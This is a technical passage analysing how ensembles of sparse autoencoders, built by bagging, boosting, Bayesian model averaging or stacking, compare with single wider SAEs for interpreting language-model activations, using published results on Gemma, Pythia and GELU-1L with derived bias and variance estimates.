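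As models grew, disagreement fell as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20, while the avoidable loss fell faster in every family, with exponents from 0.16 to 0.31. Part of the reason is that members continue to disagree about hard-to-predict tokens long after they agree about easy ones. Because disagreement falls more slowly, the share of the error visible as disagreement grows with size, but extrapolating to a trillion parameters still puts that share between 13% and 33%, depending on the family.

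The two rates yield a crossover size. Suppose the part of the loss that depends on size is $aN^{-\alpha}$ and the disagreement of a very large ensemble is $cN^{-\gamma}$. On the same training data, making a model $J$ times as large removes $aN^{-\alpha}(1 - J^{-\alpha})$, and averaging $J$ models removes $cN^{-\gamma}(1 - 1/J)$. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\gamma$, the benefit of enlarging fades faster, and the two are equal when each member has

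$$N^* = \left[\frac{a\,(1 - J^{-\alpha})}{c\,(1 - 1/J)}\right]^{1/(\alpha - \gamma)}$$

parameters. Above this size, the ensemble wins. The crossover comes later if the single model may spend part of the same compute on more data instead of only more parameters.

This formula is much better at predicting that a crossover exists than at locating it. If the two exponents differ by 0.1, the bracket is raised to the tenth power, so a 20% error in $a$ changes the answer sixfold. For pairs of models from the Pythia family, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the crossover between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For pairs from the DataDecide family, compared at equal training compute, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about how much of the loss is unavoidable.

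At the sizes they could test, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model on ordinary text. Among their own models, an ensemble of three with 51 million parameters each had a loss of 0.795 nats per byte, against 0.764 for one model of 170 million trained on the same amount of data. Averaging lowered the small model's loss by 0.018, while enlarging lowered it by 0.049. The gap was wider at 6.5 million parameters per member, where averaging lowered the loss by 0.024 and enlarging to 21 million lowered it by 0.083.

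One of the exceptions depended on what the comparison held equal. A pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each beat a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. The pair only tied with a 598-million-parameter model that used the same compute to train on more text. Ensembles did better on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, where many beat the larger model. Their members also disagreed more on this material, sometimes several times as much as on ordinary text.

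Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured what happens when members share their early training and branch off later. The fraction of disagreement lost followed

$$0.857 \times (\text{shared fraction of training})^{0.445}$$

which gives an estimated loss of 63% when members share half their training. In the correlated form of the rule, this is roughly a $\rho$ of 0.63. For a pair, sharing half the training saves only a quarter of the compute. The formula comes from small models with one set of runs per size, and nobody appears to have tested it on SAEs, but it is a warning against making eight cheap SAEs by branching from one that is half trained.

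Training late-branching pairs with a reward for disagreement did not help much either. Their disagreement more than doubled, but the members became less accurate, which cancelled between 93% and 106% of the extra benefit.

### Which case SAEs resemble

SAEs are closer to Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' models than to Kim and colleagues' in how much data is available, because a researcher can produce new activations by running more text through the language model. Gadgil and colleagues' narrow Gemma SAEs had about 50,000 activations per latent, far too many to memorise, and Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that even heavy reuse of data does limited harm. SAEs like these are therefore unlikely to have much of the variance that comes from overfitting scarce data. Dern and colleagues' tie doesn't apply to them either, because it requires more features than training examples. *No Free Lunch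 From Random Feature Ensembles* notes that when there are fewer features than examples, one larger random-feature model commonly beats an ensemble with more features in total.

SAEs have another possible source of variance, though. Their training has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve even though better ones exist elsewhere. The solution a run reaches depends on the seed, and more data may not change that, so runs on identical activations can produce substantially different dictionaries.

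However, $V$ can be small even when the dictionaries differ, because it measures differences between the reconstructions. Two different sets of decoder vectors can produce almost the same reconstruction, just as two different pairs of directions can describe every point in the same plane. A low rate of matching latents between seeds is therefore weak evidence that averaging will reduce the error.

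An invented example shows what averaging does when seeds really do find different things. Suppose an underlying feature is at right angles to all the others and has strength 1 when active, and that an SAE either reconstructs it perfectly or misses it altogether. If each narrow SAE has a probability $p$ of capturing the feature, the average over endlessly many seeds writes it back at strength $p$. The bias is then $(1-p)^2$ and the variance $p(1-p)$. The last column gives the probability of capture that a single wide SAE would need in order to match eight narrow ones:

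| Narrow SAE's chance of capture | Error of one | Error of eight averaged | Chance a wide SAE needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 72% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 18% |

Averaging works well for features that nearly every seed finds, because the other SAEs compensate for an occasional miss. It works poorly for features that few seeds find, because the SAEs that missed the feature dilute the contribution of those that found it. A wide SAE needs only a modestly better chance of capturing such features to outperform the average. The result therefore depends partly on whether the wide SAE uses its extra latents for features the narrow ones usually miss. The dilution affects only the reconstruction, so a latent that found a rare feature remains in the ensemble's combined dictionary, where a researcher can examine it.

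Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4 can be used to estimate how large $V$ must be for averaging to do better. In the earlier example, making an SAE eight times as wide lowered its predicted error from 0.51 to 0.42. Averaging eight small SAEs would beat that only if $V$ were at least about a fifth of the small SAE's error. If the wide SAE can also have as many active latents as the eight small ones combined, its predicted error falls to 0.30, and averaging would do better only if at least nearly half of the small SAE's error came from its seed.

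## Training and combining sparse autoencoders by bagging and boosting

The errors that Gadgil and colleagues published are enough to calculate $V$ in the formula $B + V/J$ for three language models. $V$ was large enough on only one model for the average of eight narrow SAEs to beat the expanded SAE, but boosting beat the expanded SAE on all three.

### Bagging step by step

Bagging is short for bootstrap aggregating. In its classic form, each model trains on its own random resample of the data, and the ensemble averages their predictions. Gadgil and colleagues call their version naive because it skips the resampling. All the SAEs train on the same activations, so only their initial weights make them differ, and this avoids storing resampled copies of hundreds of millions of activations. The SAEs could still be expected to differ, because Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained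 on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a width, a sparsity setting and a learning rate for one base SAE.
2. Initialise $J$ copies with different seeds.
3. Train each copy separately on the same activations, with the usual loss.
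4. Give a new activation $x$ to every copy and average the reconstructions:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bag}} = \frac{1}{J}\left(\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2 + \dots + \hat{x}_J\right)$$

### Averaging the outputs pools the latents

Averaging eight models sounds as if it would blur their concepts together. It doesn't, and the proof takes two lines. Let $f_{ij}$ be the value of latent $i$ in SAE $j$, $d_{ij}$ its decoder vector and $b_j$ the decoder bias of SAE $j$. Then

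$$\hat{x}_{\text{bag}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}\Big)$$

$$\phantom{\hat{x}_{\text{bag}}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f_{ij}}{J}\,d_{ij}$$

The second line is the reconstruction of a single SAE with $Jm$ latents. Its dictionary consists of the $J$ dictionaries side by side, and its latent values are the original values divided by $J$. Gadgil and colleagues prove the same result for any set of weights.

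Suppose all eight SAEs have a latent for French with the same decoder vector, and each takes the value 4 on some token. The ensemble then has eight French latents with a value of 0.5, which together reconstruct the full 4. If only one SAE has a latent for legal citations, with a value of 2, the ensemble reconstructs legal citations at 0.25. Dividing a latent's values by eight does not change which texts activate it, but it matters to anyone who edits the model's activations, because setting one of the eight French latents to zero removes only an eighth of the French contribution.

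Pooling keeps every duplicate, but a researcher could instead select latents from the pool. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) removed near-duplicates from the latents of many seeds and built a new SAE of ordinary width from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one.

### Boosting step by step

In boosting, the first SAE trains on $r_1 = x$, and each later SAE trains on the error that the earlier ones leave. The function $g_j$ is SAE $j$'s encoder and decoder together.

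1. Train SAE $j$ to reconstruct $r_j$, by minimising $\lVert r_j - g_j(r_j) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f_j(r_j))$.
2. Freeze it and subtract its output, so that $r_{j+1} = r_j - g_j(r_j)$.
3. Initialise the next SAE and return to the first step, until there are $J$ of them.
4. Add the outputs:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{boost}} = g_1(r_1) + g_2(r_2) + \dots + g_J(r_J)$$

The ensemble's error is $r_{J+1}$, the residual left after the last SAE. Adding another SAE therefore lowers the error as long as its output approximates that residual better than a zero vector would.

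Adding the outputs also pools the dictionaries, this time without scaling them down. The encoders in a bagged ensemble all take $x$ as input, so the whole ensemble is still a network with one hidden layer. In a boosted ensemble, however, the second encoder takes $r_2$ as input, which depends on which latents the first SAE activated. A latent from the fourth SAE responds to a pattern in the error left by the first three, so a researcher has to run those three to know whether it fires.

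*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design that uses the same kind of subtraction within one dictionary. At each step, it finds the decoder vector that best matches the current leftover and subtracts that vector's contribution. Boosting, by contrast, uses a separate dictionary for each step.

Gadgil and colleagues justify bagging on the grounds that it reduces variance. For boosting, they prove that the bias stays below a constant if the error on the training activations does and if new activations behave like the training ones. Most of the conclusion is already in those assumptions, and they themselves call the result "not surprising". They also note that it could fail, for instance, when the new activations come from a different kind of text.

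### What is left for the later SAEs

The leftover of an SAE contains parts of the features it learned as well as the features it missed. In the worked example with three latents, the activation was $(5, 4)$ and the reconstruction was $(4.7, 3.6)$. The leftover is $(0.3, 0.4)$, or $0.5 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which is in the direction of the French latent, because that latent had a value of 4.5 when the full strength was 5. A second SAE could lower its loss by learning French again. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a new latent with a value of 0.475 in that direction would cut the loss on this token from 0.25 to about 0.02.

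Most of the shortfall in that example comes from the encoder bias, but the L1 penalty causes some shrinkage even with a perfect encoder. If latent $i$ is active and its decoder vector has length one, the loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to $f_i$ is zero:

$$-2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) = \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Every active latent thus leaves a little of its own direction in the leftover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best possible dictionaries under this kind of loss and derives further constraints on how the leftover relates to the latents. Some of the structure in the leftover therefore comes from how researchers train SAEs and is weak evidence about the language model.

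TopK SAEs have no penalty and no shrinkage of this kind, but they leave out every latent below the cut. If $k$ is 128, the contribution of the 129th-ranked latent stays in the leftover, where the next SAE may learn it again.

Relearning seems to have been uncommon. Gadgil and colleagues counted the latents that had no near-copy in the same ensemble, where a near-copy is another latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In boosted ensembles, over 99% of latents had no near-copy with ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, compared with 91% with TopK SAEs. The lower TopK figure would fit with later SAEs relearning what fell below the cut. In bagged ensembles, only 39% to 46% of latents had no near-copy.

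A harder problem for boosting is that some of the error left by the previous SAE may contain little worth learning. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) took an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and split its error into a linear function of the activation and a remainder. The paper then trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the remainder reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable latents. A boosted SAE has to train on the whole error, including this remainder.

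### The test on three language models

Gadgil and colleagues trained a different kind of SAE on each of three language models: ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L, a one-layer model with 3.1 million parameters; TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M; and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B. The base SAEs had about 16,000 latents, while the expanded SAEs and ensembles of eight each had about 130,000. They trained each SAE on 800 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and measured the results on another 7 million. They chose the base SAE's settings to bring its explained variance close to 90%, and ran every option five times.

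The table gives the mean squared error, with explained variance in brackets:

| Option | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE | 41.7 (87.5%) | 33.0 (90.6%) | 717 (92.0%) |
| Expanded SAE | 17.9 (94.6%) | 4.4 (98.7%) | 472 (94.8%) |
| Bagging, 8 SAEs | 35.1 (89.5%) | 24.7 (92.9%) | 234 (97.4%) |
| Boosting, 8 SAEs | 12.5 (96.1%) | 0.8 (99.8%) | 47 (99.5%) |

Boosting had the lowest error on every model. Bagging always improved on the base SAE but beat the expanded SAE only on Gemma. The language model, the layer and the type of SAE all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment which one caused the different result on Gemma.

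The boosted SAEs after the first reconstructed their targets much less well than the first did. On average, each removed about 16% of the squared error it received on GELU-1L, 41% on Pythia-160M and 32% on Gemma. Where the penalty allowed the number of active latents to vary, the later SAEs also had fewer of them. Gadgil and colleagues kept $\lambda$ the same throughout, so the penalty weighed more heavily as the targets shrank. On Gemma, the first SAE had about 950 active latents per token and the later ones about 250 each.

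Squared error may understate how well bagging works. Gadgil and colleagues also replaced the language model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well it still predicted text, on a scale where 1 means as well as with the original activations. On Pythia-160M, bagging scored 0.983 and the expanded SAE 0.978, although the expanded SAE had less than a fifth of bagging's squared error. Perhaps the expanded SAE gained most of its reconstruction accuracy in directions that matter little for predicting text. Bagging also scored higher than the expanded SAE on Gemma (1.000 against 0.978) and on Pythia-70M (0.995 against 0.985). Boosting scored between 0.997 and 1.000 on all three models.

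### How much of the error came from the seed

The error of the base SAE is $B + V$ and that of the bagged ensemble is $B + V/8$. Two equations with two unknowns give

$$V = \tfrac{8}{7}\,(\text{base error} - \text{bagged error}), \qquad B = \text{base error} - V$$

The values of $B$ and $V$ below are a new calculation from Gadgil and colleagues' mean errors, not figures that they report:

| Model | $B$ | $V$ | Share of base error due to the seed | Expanded SAE's error | Copies needed to beat it |
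|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 34.2 | 7.5 | 18% | 17.9 | No number is enough |
| Pythia-160M | 23.5 | 9.4 | 29% | 4.4 | No number is enough |
| Gemma 2-2B | 165 | 551 | 77% | 472 | 2 |

On GELU-1L and Pythia-160M, the bias alone is larger than the expanded SAE's total error, so even averaging a thousand narrow SAEs would do worse than it.

On Gemma, two copies would already have an error of about 441. Bagging eight copies took longer than training the expanded SAE, but eight are not needed. Five would fit into the expanded SAE's training time and have an error of about 275. Chance differences between runs cannot explain the result either, because the margins on the two Gemma errors are about 6 each and could shift $V$ by at most 14.

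### How strong the expanded SAEs were

A more serious question is whether the expanded SAE on Gemma was as good as it should have been. The number of active latents is a useful clue. Gadgil and colleagues report L0 as a share of all latents, and multiplying by the width gives these approximate totals:

| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the activation | 512 | 768 | 2,304 |
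| Base SAE | 380 | 128 | 950 |
| Boosting, also the target for the expanded SAE | 790 | 1,024 | 2,700 |
| Bagging | 3,000 | 1,024 | 7,600 |

On Gemma, bagging had almost three times as many active latents as the expanded SAE was meant to have. This difference alone does not explain why bagging won, because two bagged copies would have about 1,900 active latents, fewer than the expanded SAE's target, and still have a lower calculated error. On Pythia-160M, all three options have the same total number of active latents, and bagging lost badly.

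The expanded SAE on Gemma performed poorly for its number of active latents. Its target was more active latents than the activation has dimensions, which should make reconstruction easy, and the boosted ensemble explained 99.5% of the variance with the same number. The expanded SAE explained 94.8%, less than three percentage points more than a base SAE with about a third as many active latents.

Poor tuning is a plausible reason. Gadgil and colleagues searched for a good learning rate only on GELU-1L and reused it for the base SAEs on the two larger models, where they varied only the sparsity setting. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs usually need smaller learning rates. The Gemma base SAE also looks unusual, with 950 active latents per token. The Gemma Scope SAE in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* had about the same width but only about 60. The comparison is rough,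 since that SAE came from a different layer and Gadgil and colleagues aimed for 90% explained variance.

If the Gemma SAEs were noisy because of their settings, averaging removed noise that better settings might have prevented. Averaging would still help someone who already has several such SAEs, but that benefit would be a poor reason to choose eight narrow SAEs over a well-tuned wide one.

Boosting's advantage is harder to dismiss because it appeared on all three models at roughly matched L0. However, boosting took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long to train, and the researchers could have used that extra time to search properly for the expanded SAE's learning rate. On GELU-1L, where they did run this search, boosting had its smallest relative lead (12.5 against 17.9).

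### Are the latents more reproducible?

The table gives two scores from Gadgil and colleagues, stability and interpretability. Both have a maximum of 1, and higher is better. The stability score is the average match between a latent and its nearest counterpart in other runs. For the interpretability score, a language model describes each latent from example texts, then uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

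| Score | Option | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Base SAE | 0.705 | 0.677 | 0.581 |
| Stability | Bagging | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.633 |
| Stability | Boosting | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.583 |
| Interpretability | Base SAE | 0.690 | 0.840 | 0.803 |
| Interpretability | Bagging | 0.738 | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| Interpretability | Boosting | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.814 |

Bagging raises the stability score without making the latents more stable. The latents in a bagged ensemble are those of ordinary base SAEs, but each is matched against the latents of 32 SAEs instead of four. The best match among 32 SAEs is always at least as good as the best among four of them, so the whole increase comes from having more SAEs to search for a match.

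Boosted latents also have 32 SAEs to match against, yet they score about the same as base latents matched against four. Latents from the later stages are therefore probably less reproducible than those from the first. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that boosting learns more specific features, which would have this effect.

On Pythia-160M, the extra candidates explain only about 0.05 of the gap between bagging (0.73) and the expanded SAE (0.20). The rest is the difference between one narrow SAE (0.68) and one wide SAE, so a researcher would get it without an ensemble.

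Even so, 0.20 is suspiciously low. Each latent in the expanded SAE had half a million possible matches, and in 768 dimensions the closest of half a million random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.17 to a given direction. Most of the wide SAE's latents were therefore hardly more alike between runs than random directions would be. They may have died early in training and stayed near their random starting points. Width does not make this inevitable, since Gao and colleagues kept most latents alive in a far wider TopK SAE. The Pythia result is good evidence that this wide SAE had an unreliable dictionary, but much weaker evidence about wide SAEs in general.

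### Whether a high total L0 matters

In a single SAE, 7,600 active latents would be a concern, because researchers want a short list of active concepts for each token. Gadgil and colleagues argue that much of bagging's total comes from redundant latents, which raise the count without adding new directions. The interpretability scores suggest that the individual latents are about as easy to describe as those of a base SAE.

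For bagging, that second point is true almost by definition, since the latents are the same ones. The comparison does show how noisy the measurement is. On Pythia-160M, the bagged latents scored 0.017 higher than the base latents, several times the stated margins, when the real difference should be close to zero. On GELU-1L, the margins for both were above 0.12. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs, and found a similar problem, with scores for the same SAE varying more between repeated measurements than researchers had assumed.

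The scores are more informative for boosting, because its later SAEs do have new latents. The scores suggest that these latents are interpretable, when they could easily have been meaningless fragments of error. Boosting scored slightly above the base SAE on Gemma and Pythia-160M, and well above it on GELU-1L, though the base SAE's margin of error there was very wide.

Neither answer helps someone who wants to explain a single token. Even if a thousand latents each have a clear description, the full list can be too long to read as an explanation of one activation. Removing duplicates would shorten the list for bagging but do little for boosting, which has few duplicates and still activates about 2,700 latents per token on Gemma.

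### Boosting an existing SAE for a new domain

Boosting may make most sense when a researcher already has a good general SAE and needs it to work on text from an unfamiliar domain. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) freeze the general SAE, run it on text from the new domain and train a small second SAE to predict the general SAE's errors. They call this method SAE Boost.

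SAE Boost differs from ordinary boosting in what the second SAE reads. Its target is the error, but its input is the original activation:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{trained so that} \quad \hat{e} \approx x - \hat{x}$$

Both encoders can therefore run side by side, and the result is an ordinary SAE with a few more latents. The second SAE also has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction of a token when none of its latents fire.

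Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token, and trained them on a billion tokens from each domain. The natural rival is to add 1,024 latents to the general SAE's own dictionary and train only those. The table compares the two on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with explained variance first and L0 in brackets:

| Test text | General SAE | With SAE Boost | With an extended dictionary |
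|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% (47) | 71.6% (52) | 72.6% (56) |
| Russian | 45.5% (57) | 72.5% (62) | 74.1% (71) |
| UN debates | 69.3% (56) | 77.4% (61) | 77.4% (64) |

The general SAE was so poor on Russian that using its reconstructions raised the language model's loss to 4.72 nats per token. SAE Boost reduced the loss to 2.06. Extending the dictionary fitted chemistry and Russian slightly better than SAE Boost did, but it used more active latents and lowered explained variance on general text by up to about one percentage point, compared with at most 0.2 points for SAE Boost. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates gave the best fit to them (85.0%) but lowered explained variance on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%.

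These gains per latent are much larger than those in the eight-SAE ensembles, probably because the general SAE still had so much to learn. Dorrell found that trained SAEs meet the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data but increasingly fail to meet them as the data becomes less similar to it.

The new latents also seem to describe the new domain. Koriagin and colleagues used a language model to describe latents and predict where they fire, and the predictions scored 0.75 on average for the chemistry latents and 0.67 for a sample from the general SAE. But the two groups were tested on different texts, and chemistry may simply be easier to recognise. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *domain specific saes*, describes a fairer comparison. Two people rated latents without knowing their origin. Half came from small SAEs trained on a general SAE's errors, and half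 from small SAEs trained directly on the same textbooks. The raters marked 22 of 200 latents from the SAEs trained on errors as particularly good, and 7 from those trained directly on the textbooks. The SAEs trained on errors also found rarer features, but training directly on the textbooks, or fine-tuning the general SAE, preserved slightly more of the language model's ability to predict text.

Several SAEs for different domains can run together. With all three attached, explained variance on Russian fell only from 72.5% to 71.4%, and on general text it stayed above 71%. Training them too briefly is riskier. Koriagin and colleagues found that a second SAE trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%, because its undertrained latents fired when they should not have. They recommend checking general text throughout training, since performance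 on the new domain alone would not reveal this problem.

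## Weighting the models by Bayesian model averaging or stacking

Bagging gives each of $J$ SAEs the weight $1/J$, and boosting gives each a weight of 1. Gadgil and colleagues define an SAE ensemble more generally, as a sum of outputs with any non-negative weights, so a researcher could also estimate the weights from data. Statisticians mostly do this by Bayesian model averaging (BMA) or stacking. BMA weights each model by the probability, given the data, that it is the true one. Stacking uses the weights that make the combined prediction best on data the models did not train on. SAEs train on so much data that BMA would in practice give one SAE all the weight, so stacking is the better choice for most ensembles.

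### Bayes' rule applied to models

Suppose there are $K$ candidate models, $M_1$ to $M_K$, and some data $D$. The researcher first gives each model a prior probability $P(M_k)$, often $1/K$. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior probability, which is the model's weight:

$$P(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_{i} p(D \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}$$

The term $p(D \mid M_k)$ is the marginal likelihood. It is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all the parameter values that the model allowed in advance. The prediction for a new quantity $y$ is then a weighted average:

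$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_{k} P(M_k \mid D)\; p(y \mid D, M_k)$$

In *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, Steel (2017) derives both formulas from the rules of probability by treating which model is true as another unknown.

Bayesian model averaging weights depend heavily on prior assumptions that hardly affect the models' estimates. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 barely changes the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. Steel warns that this sensitivity does not go away with more data.

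BMA also gives a probability for each variable. The posterior inclusion probability, as *BayesVarSel* (2016) defines it, is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the models that contain the variable. In this invented example, a researcher uses two latents, A and B, to predict whether a sentence contains a legal citation:

| Latents in the model | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
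| A only | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.35 |

The inclusion probability is 0.80 for latent A and 0.50 for latent B.

### Giving an SAE a likelihood

An SAE returns a reconstruction, not a probability, so BMA needs an extra assumption. The simplest is to treat the reconstruction as the mean of a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the activation's $n$ dimensions:

$$\log p(x \mid M) = -\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

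*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the squared error in the SAE loss is a negative log likelihood and the sparsity penalty is a negative log prior, so training optimizes for the most probable latent values given the activation.

However, the Gaussian formula scores SAEs too highly, because an SAE's input is the activation it is supposed to predict. A network that copied its input would get a perfect score. A true marginal likelihood would average over all the latent values the prior allows, which is very hard to compute with thousands of latents. Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, used Bayesian model selection to choose the sparsity and dictionary size of a sparse-coding model, a forerunner of the SAE. They found that extremely sparse codes suited natural images best, with a dictionary only modestly larger than the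 number of dimensions. This is a precedent for scoring dictionaries by likelihood, though they used the scores to choose one model rather than average several.

### How one SAE takes all the weight

Suppose two SAEs have equal prior probabilities and one has a log likelihood that is better by one millionth of a nat per token. If the tokens are independent, their likelihoods multiply and these small advantages add up:

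| Tokens | Total advantage | Weight of the better SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 nats | 52% |
| 1 million | 1 nat | 73% |
| 10 million | 10 nats | 99.995% |
| 800 million | 800 nats | All but about 1 part in 10³⁴⁷ |

Two real SAEs would almost never be this close. Gadgil and colleagues' base SAE for Gemma had a squared error of 717 over 2,304 dimensions, which makes $\sigma^2$ about 0.31. A difference of one millionth of a nat is then a difference of less than a billionth of that error. If the two errors were 717 and 718, the better SAE would gain about 1.6 nats per token, and ten average tokens would be enough to give it almost all the weight.

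Tokens are not independent, so multiplying their likelihoods exaggerates the evidence. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. But even if 800 million tokens provided only as much evidence as 8 million independent ones, the better SAE in the table would still get 99.97% of the weight.

The winner may also be decided by chance. Suppose the difference between the two SAEs varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Over 800 million independent tokens, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 28,000 nats, 35 times the true advantage of 800 nats. One SAE would still get practically all the weight, but it could easily be the other one on a different sample of text.

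Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found this behaviour in a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy. On the original data, one model had a probability of 0.99. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, some model had a probability above 0.99 in 35% of the samples, but the winners included five different models. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) describes the same problem in the study of evolutionary trees, where Bayesian selection among nearly equally wrong models selects one with high confidence and rejects the others.

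### Minka's argument

BMA is supposed to collapse onto one model. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls BMA "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one of the models generated all the data, and it spreads the weight only while there are too few data to tell which one. If two classifiers have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA puts all the weight on the second, given enough data.

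Minka illustrates the drawback with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle serves as a classifier. An equal vote among the three is always right. BMA instead moves its weight towards whichever circle fits slightly better, so its accuracy falls as the data increase.

BMA would also give nearly all the weight to one model when combining SAEs. On Gemma, averaging eight SAEs with equal weights cut the squared error from 717 to 234, but BMA weights would have left it close to 717.

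Minka's remedy is to apply the Bayesian method to combinations of models. Each candidate is then a set of weights for all the models, and with more data, BMA assigns more probability to the best combination.

### Is one of the SAEs true?

Statisticians distinguish three settings. In an M-closed problem, the true model is on the list of candidates, but nobody knows which one it is. In an M-complete problem, a true model exists and the researcher has some conception of it, but it is not on the list, perhaps because it is too complicated to use. In an M-open problem, the researcher knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down. In *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, Le and Clarke (2016) reserve "M-open" for problems in which the researcher cannot conceive of a true model.

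BMA belongs to the M-closed setting, which applies to SAEs only in synthetic experiments where the researcher has planted the features. For real activations, the SAE's assumptions are known to be wrong. Lubana and colleagues show that its loss implies that latents are independent from one token to the next and that about the same number are active throughout a text. In the language models they tested, activations depended strongly on context and grew more complex as the text went on. The problem is M-open by Yao and colleagues' definition. In Le and Clarke's stricter terms, one could call it M-complete, since the language model and its text produce the activations by a definite process, though that process is not one of the SAEs.

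Steel defends BMA even when every candidate is wrong. The prior can express which models are likely to be useful approximations of the truth, and a weighted average can come closer to the truth than any one of them. This defence is fair when the weights stay spread out, but it helps little with millions of tokens, because BMA then converges on the single candidate closest to the truth, even if a combination would be closer.

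### Stacking

Stacking drops the question of which model is true. For models that give probabilities, Yao and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the average log score on $T$ observations:

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_t \mid y_{-t}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $y_{-t}$ means all the data except observation $t$, so no model is scored on an observation it was fitted to. Refitting every model $T$ times would take a lot of computation, so Yao and colleagues use an approximation. Activations are plentiful, so an SAE researcher can set some text aside for scoring instead. Setting aside whole documents is best, because neighbouring tokens are so similar.

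The older form, stacking of means, combines the predictions themselves. For SAEs it minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\lVert x_t - \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,\hat{x}_{j,t} \Big\rVert^2$$

under the same constraints. Yao and colleagues prefer the version for probabilities, because many different sets of weights can give the same mean and some of them describe the spread of the data badly. For an SAE ensemble the older form is the better match, since the researcher wants an accurate averaged reconstruction. Suppose two SAEs miss an activation by the same amount in opposite directions. Their average is exactly right. A mixture of two Gaussians centred on the two wrong answers gets no credit for that.

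Because the weights add up to one, the ensemble's error is the weighted sum of its members' errors. Let $C_{jk}$ be the average product of the errors of SAEs $j$ and $k$. For two SAEs, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{C_{22} - C_{12}}{C_{11} + C_{22} - 2C_{12}}$$

with any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. These invented cases have the same two SAEs' errors, 10 and 12, and differ in how much error the two share:

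| Shared error $C_{12}$ | Weight of the better SAE | Error after stacking | Error under BMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 6.4 | 10 |
| 9 | 75% | 9.75 | 10 |
| 10.5 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

Giving a worse sparse autoencoder nearly half the weight can be justified if its errors differ from those of the better one. Bayesian model averaging doesn't account for this because it scores each model separately.

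If the members differ only in their seed, they all have the same expected error and every pair has the same amount in common. By symmetry, the best weights are then equal, so estimating the weights can only add noise.

### Should the weights sum to one?

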